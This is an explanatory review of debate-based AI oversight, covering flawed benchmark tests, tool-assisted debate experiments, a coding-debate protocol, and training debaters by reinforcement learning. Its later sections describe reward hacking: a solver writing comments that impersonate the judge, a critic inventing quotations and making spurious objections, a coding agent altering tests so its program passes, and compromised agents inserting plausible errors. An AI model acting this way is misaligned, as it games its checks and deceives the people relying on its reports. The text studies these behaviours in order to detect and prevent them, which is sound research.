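Real tests also have the opposite flaw. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects, and a model solves one only if its code changes pass every test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit, published that February, of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

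The tests in 35.5% of the audited problems required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair could fail for using another name. In a further 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features the description hadn't requested. If a debate were decided by tests like these, a debater with a correct program could lose.

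The auditors chose problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the rate among the 362 problems they did not audit is unknown.

OpenAI then recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests that cover too little, which lets incomplete repairs pass. Engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and a review by AI agents did so in 4.1%. Neither figure is *f*, because both count faulty tasks rather than wrong answers that pass.

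Faulty tests also distort experiments that use them only for scoring. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing the set raised the measured accuracy of their judges by 20 to 25 points, which is more than most of the differences between debate methods. The debates often revealed these faults, because two models that disagreed about a program had sometimes read an unclear instruction differently. Debate may therefore be useful for checking an oracle before relying on it.

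An operator can estimate *f* by running programs known to be wrong through the tests and counting how many pass, and *t* by running programs known to be correct. If 12 of 60 wrong programs pass, the estimate for *f* is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 32%. The wrong programs should include some that a person or model wrote to get past the tests, since accidental mistakes alone will make the test suite look safer than it is.

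### Experiments with checks and tools during the debate

Chen and colleagues' debates about errors in GPT-4's responses included a hard oracle, an exact-match check on the debaters' quotations like the one Khan and colleagues used. The table compares F2 scores with and without this system when Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini debate to inform the judge.

| Task | With quotation check | Without |
|---|---|---|
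| Maths problems | 89.88 | 89.69 |
| Fact verification | 88.98 | 88.30 |
| Answerability | 79.74 | 80.47 |
| Average | 86.20 | 86.15 |

The quotation check made almost no difference in this single run. It helped slightly with fact verification, where the source text matters most, but the answerability score fell by about the same amount for unclear reasons. The judge could read the whole source, so it needed the check less. The check should help more when the judge can't see the text, as in the debates about stories.

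Two other experiments gave debaters tools that could be wrong, so neither tested a hard oracle. In *DART* (Sivakumaran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three different vision-language models, which can interpret images as well as text, answered a question about a picture. Another model looked for points on which they disagreed and chose tools to settle them, such as an object detector or a text reader. For example, if the three disagreed about the markings on a plane, this other model could call a tool that describes colours and markings. The three models then revised their answers once, and a further model chose the final answer.

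| Method | A-OKVQA (everyday knowledge) | MMMU (academic subjects) | NaturalBench (tricky visual details) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two systems that plan tool use from the question alone | 49.9 | 54.0 | 77.2 |
| Best single model, vote over five answers | 64.6 | 60.8 | 80.1 |
| Debate with a judge, no tools | 65.5 | 63.1 | 81.3 |
| DART | 68.9 | 65.5 | 82.5 |

Adding tools to the debate raised scores by 1.2 to 3.4 points. With three copies of one model, the gain was only 0.4 to 2.3 points, possibly because copies make the same visual mistakes and so disagree less often. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of computation, and a vote over five answers used fewer model calls than DART. It also can't isolate the effect of choosing tools by disagreement, because the debate it used as a baseline had no tools.

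DART's agents were told to believe a tool whenever it contradicted them. That is sensible with a calculator, but an object detector can miss an object. All three agents may then abandon a correct answer because of the same tool error, and the panel will look more certain than before.

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had two debaters look up evidence for a factual claim, one in a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other on the web. In each round after the first, each debater could change its search in response to what the opponent had said. If they still disagreed after three rounds, a judge model decided. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over four sets of 200 claims, with GPT-4o-mini in every role.

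| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, no tools | 47.0 |
| One model that searches Wikipedia | 44.0 |
| Two debaters, no tools | 51.8 |
| Both search the web | 62.9 |
| Both search Wikipedia | 63.3 |
| A different debate method, with evidence collected once at the start | 68.0 |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other the web | 71.0 |

Evidence mattered more than discussion alone. Accuracy was about eight points higher when the two debaters had different sources than when they shared one, which fits the earlier argument for panels whose members hold different evidence. Searching again in each round seems to matter less. When the debaters kept their original search results, accuracy fell by 0 to 2.5 points, depending on the set of claims. With 200 claims, differences that small could be due to chance.

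The single model is a weak comparison because its search tool made it less accurate than it was with no tool. A fairer comparison would give a single model both sources and as many searches as the two debaters made. Without that, the experiment shows that debaters benefit from evidence, but not that a debate is necessary to get that benefit.

Tool-MAD also scores how faithfully each reply reflects its sources, and ends the debate early only if the debaters agree and both score high enough. A language model assigns these scores, and an accurate summary of a false web page would score highly, so agreement plus high scores is still not a hard check.

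Only Tool-MAD comes close to testing tools and a round limit together. On one set of claims, its accuracy rose until the third round and fell slightly in the fourth. Chen and colleagues used a hard oracle, but they removed it in one test and varied the number of rounds in another. None of these experiments shows whether a good check makes it safe to stop earlier or makes extra rounds more useful. The protocol below combines findings from separate studies and still needs to be tested as a whole.

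### A protocol for a coding question

1. **Fix the rules first.** Choose the tests, a time limit for each run, a cap of two rounds, and a person to receive unresolved claims. Hold back some tests that the agents never see.
2. **Collect independent programs.** Have each agent write one, save them all, and run the available tests. If these cover everything that matters, return a program that passes and skip the debate.
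3. **Name one disputed claim.** A critic names an input and the result a correct program should give, and quotes the requirement it relies on. Software confirms that the quotation is exact. This resembles the reply format that Wang and Yang proposed, but theirs had no outside check, so an agent could satisfy it with a false fact.
4. **Run the test.** The system runs every program on that input and records the output. No judge or debater can overrule what the programs did.
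5. **Allow one reply.** An author whose program failed may revise it, or argue that the expected result is wrong by quoting the task. A revised program has to pass all the earlier tests again. This ends the round.
6. **Stop after two rounds.** The second round gives the critic a chance to test the revisions. In the three pairings where a critic helped, one on code and two on logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's verdict after a full debate matched its verdict after the critic's first message 94–99% of the time, so a higher cap needs evidence that it helps.
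7. **Leave unresolved claims unresolved.** Neither side wins a claim that no check has settled, and the agents don't vote on it. If the claim could change which program is right, the person decides. Otherwise, the system returns a program with a note about the claim.

In an invented example, agents A, B and C each write a program for the tree problem. A and B reject requests where *s* is less than *n*, while C correctly uses 2*n* − 1 as the minimum and also rejects any *n* below 1. All three programs pass the supplied examples, and a vote on the disputed rule would favour A and B.

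In round 1, the critic claims that *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 should produce no tree. A and B print one, while C reports that no such tree exists. A short script adds up the subtree sizes and gets 5 instead of 3, so A and B fail. They change their rule to 2*n* − 1 and pass when the system runs the tests again.

In round 2, the critic asks about *n* = 0 and *s* = 0. A and B print an empty tree, and C reports that no tree exists. The test shows what each program does, but the task doesn't specify whether *n* can be 0 or whether an empty tree is a valid answer.

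The debate has reached its limit, so the system asks the person only whether *n* can be 0, instead of giving them three programs to review. If *n* is never 0, the claim no longer matters and the system can return any of the three.

All three could still share an error that the critic never raised. A chain produces the largest possible total, *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so a correct program should reject *n* = 3 and *s* = 7. Neither round tested this. A held-back test might catch the error, and running those tests on the programs returned for a few hundred tasks would show how often such errors get through. The operator can then compare that rate with the rate for sampling and checking at the same cost.

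## Training models on debate outcomes

A debater that only follows a prompt may happen to find an argument that fools the judge, but it won't learn from the success. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model on the outcomes of many debates. Each outcome gives the model a score, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including arguments that win by exploiting a flaw in whatever decides the outcome.

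Suppose a trick appears in 1% of a model's arguments and wins 90% of the time, while its other arguments win 60%. If each training update makes arguments more common in proportion to how often they win, the odds of seeing the trick grow by half with each update. After 12 updates, it appears in more than half of the arguments. The judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate by then.

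*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without getting better at the task. The opportunities for it depend on where the reward comes from.

| Source of the reward | Needs known answers | How a wrong answer can still score well |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's consensus | No | It repeats an error that the panel shares |
| Agreement, stability and correctness | Yes | The agents agree at once and never change, which costs them only the correctness part |
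| A judge's verdict | No | It exploits the judge's systematic errors |
| A hard oracle | For some checks | It falls in a gap that the check doesn't cover |

### Training on the panel's consensus

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, turn debates into training data without an answer key. One cycle has four steps:

1. **Debate.** Several agents, usually three, answer a question. If they agree at once, the debate ends. Otherwise, they criticise their own and each other's reasoning and revise, until they agree or run out of rounds.
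2. **Label.** The agreed answer, or the majority's answer if they still disagree, becomes the training label.
3. **Train.** One model writes eight new answers to the question. Training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
4. **Replace.** The trained model takes its old place on the panel, and the cycle can start again.

The reward for each of the eight answers is

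2 × match + 0.5 × format + 0.5 × *e*<sup>−length/120</sup>

where *match* is 1 if the answer equals the label and 0 if it doesn't, *format* scores the layout, and *length* is in tokens. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the label is right. If the panel settles on a wrong answer, and the model gives that answer six times out of eight and the right one twice, the two right answers score below average. Training then makes the model less likely to solve the problem. This can happen even when the agents all made the same mistake at Round 0 and never debated.

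On GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school maths problems, three-agent debates were right 51% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. If the training questions were about as hard, roughly a quarter to a half of the labels were wrong. Training still helped, probably because the labels were right more often than the model's own answers. One cycle of training raised the accuracy of six models on GSM-Plus by an average of 8.9 points, and each trained model was more accurate alone than three agents had been in a debate.

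That average overstates the typical gain, because Srivastava and colleagues trained each model with six combinations of training length and sampling temperature, and their main results are mostly the best of the six on the test questions. Averaged over all six, the gain is 4.9 points. In some runs, accuracy on GSM8K collapsed. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 72.6% to 2.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.7% to 0.2% even at the lower temperature, which usually kept training more stable. Failures this severe are easy to notice without an answer key, but choosing the best of several working runs requires one, and this method is supposed to work without it.

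A second cycle added little and often lost some of the first one's gains. It is also unclear how much the debates contributed. In a test with three models, training on the questions the agents had agreed on immediately, as well as those they had debated, raised accuracy by another 4.4 points on average, though this also made the training set larger. The baselines were the original model and ordinary debate. Labels from a plain vote over independent answers would take less compute and might have worked as well.

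### Rewarding agreement, stability and correctness

Tang and colleagues use known answers in training. Their method, *uncertainty-driven policy optimisation* (UDPO), turns their three measures of uncertainty into rewards and adds a fourth for being right. Each agent receives

α × stability + β × agreement + γ × confidence + λ × correctness

- *Stability* is 1 minus the flip rate, this time including changes between Round 0 and Round 1.
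- *Agreement* is 1 minus average peer disagreement, so a panel that agrees from the start scores highest.
- *Confidence* is 1 minus system-level uncertainty.
- *Correctness* is 1 if the majority's final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.

The first three terms penalise corrections as well as collapses. Suppose all four weights are 1 and five agents debate for five rounds. A panel that agrees on a wrong answer at Round 0 and never changes scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. In another panel, two agents start with the right answer, three share a wrong one, and all five are right from Round 1 onwards, so the panel scores 0.85 + 0.9 + 1 + 1 = 3.75. Without the correctness term, the scores would be 3 and 2.75, and training would favour the panel that stayed wrong.

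In practice, an agent that was more uncertain before training gets larger weights for stability, agreement and confidence, and a smaller weight for correctness. If all of an agent's uncertainty scores were 0.4, the first three weights would be 1.6 times as large and the correctness weight would be divided by 1.6. The corrected panel's lead in the example would then shrink from 0.75 to about 0.23. The least certain agents therefore have the strongest incentive to agree with the others.

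The table gives accuracy in per cent for panels of five different models. A compromised agent deliberately slips plausible errors into its reasoning.

| Test | Ordinary debate | After UDPO | Ordinary debate, one agent compromised | After UDPO, one agent compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 92.3 | 54.9 | 79.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 71.8 | 88.7 | 58.7 | 82.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.4 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 85.1 |

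With three of the five agents compromised, ordinary debate scored 9.4% on GSM8K and the trained panel scored 56.2%. If the three compromised agents had always given the same wrong answer, they would have won every vote, so they must often have given right answers or different wrong answers. In a separate test with copies of Qwen-3, the attack reportedly lowered the trained panel's GSM8K score by 5.2 points, but the paper's scores for what appears to be the same panel imply a drop of 13.0 points.

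These gains are large, but they compare an untrained panel with one that also learned from correct answers. Measuring what the uncertainty terms add would require training a panel on correctness alone. The published ablation doesn't include this run, because it removes one uncertainty term at a time and always keeps correctness. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5% without the stability term, 88.2% without agreement and 84.8% without confidence.

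Each term therefore seems to help when the others are present, but adding up the losses doesn't show the terms' combined share of the gain. On CommonsenseQA, the three losses add up to 17.9 points, more than the whole gain of 16.1. The comparison with MAPPO, another way of training several agents together, doesn't show that share either. MAPPO scored 73.6% on GSM8K, but Tang and colleagues describe their version as optimising for consensus, so it may not have had the same reward for correct answers.

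### Early training against a judge

When nobody has the answers, a judge's verdict can serve as the reward. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate copies of itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The model wrote pairs of speeches for the same side, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate.

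The researchers first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts. Without this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement. Much of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. When the judge read two consultants' speeches side by side, with no rebuttals, most of the gap between consultancy and debate disappeared.

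The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment measured whether the judge chose better. It couldn't show whether training would improve a model's own answers, which is what most developers want from training.

### Less reward hacking with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that directly on competition maths. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

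In each debate, Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, and the judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's answer is right. If six favour Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. One model plays both roles and is trained on both. In the baseline, the judge reads Alice's solution without a critique. A third version replaces the judge with a program that compares Alice's answer with the known one.

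| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds roughly steady |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers, a gain of only about two points. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the paper's estimate of a 99.9% chance that debate is better is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They consider debate's steadiness during training more important. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when the baseline has peaked and would probably train past that point.

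In the baseline, Alice learned to write comments in her solutions as if she were the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic present, Alice didn't learn to write such comments, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

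Some of the steadiness may come from slower learning. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A baseline slowed down by the same amount would show how much this matters. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though.

### When the critic hacks the judge

Adding a critic also creates a second player with a reason to fool the judge. In early runs with no word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. Adding word limits worked, but the limits also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error at length.

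One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But his reward was higher whenever Alice lost, so he later almost stopped conceding and behaved the same way as a Bob whose prompt told him to attack.

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar result from Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on maths with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, and used problems from an older set, MATH, most of which the model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, a stronger model, and the word limits. The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest, since an unrestrained critic learned to exploit the judge in both.

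A solver can improve even as its judge gets worse. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and harsh critiques lower these rates to 50% and 10%. If three quarters of the solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 82.5% to 60%. But a right solution is still 40 percentage points more likely to be approved than a wrong one, so the solver still gains by being right.

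In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that Bob's honesty matters little because a developer would deploy only Alice's first answer. That is reasonable if Alice and Bob are separate models, but in these experiments they are the same model, so the model that solves the problems has also practised bluffing. It is an open question whether the habit would carry over to other work, and I would want that tested before using such a model for anything important.

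Even a helpful critic may fail to persuade the judge. Chen and colleagues suggested rewarding debaters for moving a judge towards the known answer, and Kenton and colleagues tried a similar reward. The debater Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

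Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't learn gave results no better than the baseline. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many arguments and keeping the best. Improving the critic this way added little.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then quickly hacked the judge. Debate was more robust, but Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. When Alice was given a rebuttal, the judge focused more on the mathematics, and her accuracy nearly matched what debate had achieved with the stronger judge. Early tests with the stronger judge found no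 benefit from the extra turn, so the best turn limit for training seems to depend on the judge.

In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to that of an Alice with the normal prompt. This result is mildly reassuring, but a prompt is easier to override than an aim the model acquired in earlier training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also assume that the debaters don't start out misaligned enough to collude.

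### What a hard oracle in the reward would change

The answer-checking program in the third version of the experiment is a hard oracle. Alice gains nothing by impersonating the judge, because the program reads only her final answer. If a check like this covers the whole task, a developer can train on it directly and doesn't need a debate.

It leaves other weaknesses. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still get full marks. Training will also teach the model to exploit any gaps in the tests. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a coding agent that changes the tests so that its program passes. They also note that good code has to be maintainable, which no test suite fully measures. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* adds a theoretical warning.

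Slightly unreliable feedback from the verifier can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what a model learns. The 2026 paper also finds that having debaters compete can be worse than having them cooperate, though a shared reward brings back the risk of collusion.

When an oracle covers only part of a task, a developer can multiply its score by the judge's so that a good argument can't make up for a failed check. If a program fails its tests but the judge gives it full marks, the model gets no reward, whereas averaging the two scores would still give it half the available reward for persuasion. None of the training studies here tested multiplying the scores.

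Simple checks could also restrain the critic. A text search would have caught Bob's invented quotations, and the developer could withhold his reward for any critique that contained one.

### When to stop a run

The clearest warning sign is when the judge's approval rate rises but accuracy on questions with known answers doesn't. Developers therefore need a set of these questions, even if the rest of the training has no answer key, and they must not use it to calculate the reward. In this invented example, a judge assesses 100 solutions at two points in training.

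| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions approved | 70 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| Wrong solutions approved | 5 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Approval rate | 75% | 94% |
| Checked accuracy of the solutions | 75% | 75% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The last row is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to track reward hacking. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

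MCC = (*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Here *a* is the number of correct solutions the judge approved, *b* the number of wrong solutions it rejected, *c* the number of wrong solutions it approved, and *d* the number of correct solutions it rejected. The coefficient also falls when a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions. From the approval rate alone, this would look like stricter judging.

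A model's reward can rise on new questions even if it is exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gap in reward between training questions and new ones when a judge supplied the reward than when known answers did. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A trick learned on a few questions can therefore work on all of them.

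Several other signs need no answer key:

- The critic wins almost every debate, or stops conceding.
- Critiques grow longer, or fill up with capital letters and claims of catastrophic error.
- The judge's reasoning gets much shorter.
- Solutions contain remarks about the judge or the verdict.
- On a panel trained by consensus, agreement keeps rising. This may be real progress, so it is a reason to check the answers before continuing.

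The win rate between copies of the current model can stay steady even when the model is unstable, because both sides can change together. Playing the current model against earlier versions is more informative.

A model can exploit its judge without leaving any sign in the transcript. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained open-weight models on GSM8K against judges guided only by a prompt. The judges were easy to exploit, and the winning answers were ordinary wrong solutions with nothing strange in the text, so only a comparison with the known answers would have exposed them.

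A developer should decide before the run what results will end it. With 400 checked questions and accuracy near 75%, the margin of error is about four points, so a small dip at one checkpoint is weak evidence of a real decline. If approval keeps climbing over several checkpoints while accuracy stays flat or falls, the developer should stop, return to the last version saved before the two diverged, and repair the judge or the rules. For tasks with no definite answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That judge can miss the same errors as the weaker one, so people would still need to check a sample of its verdicts.
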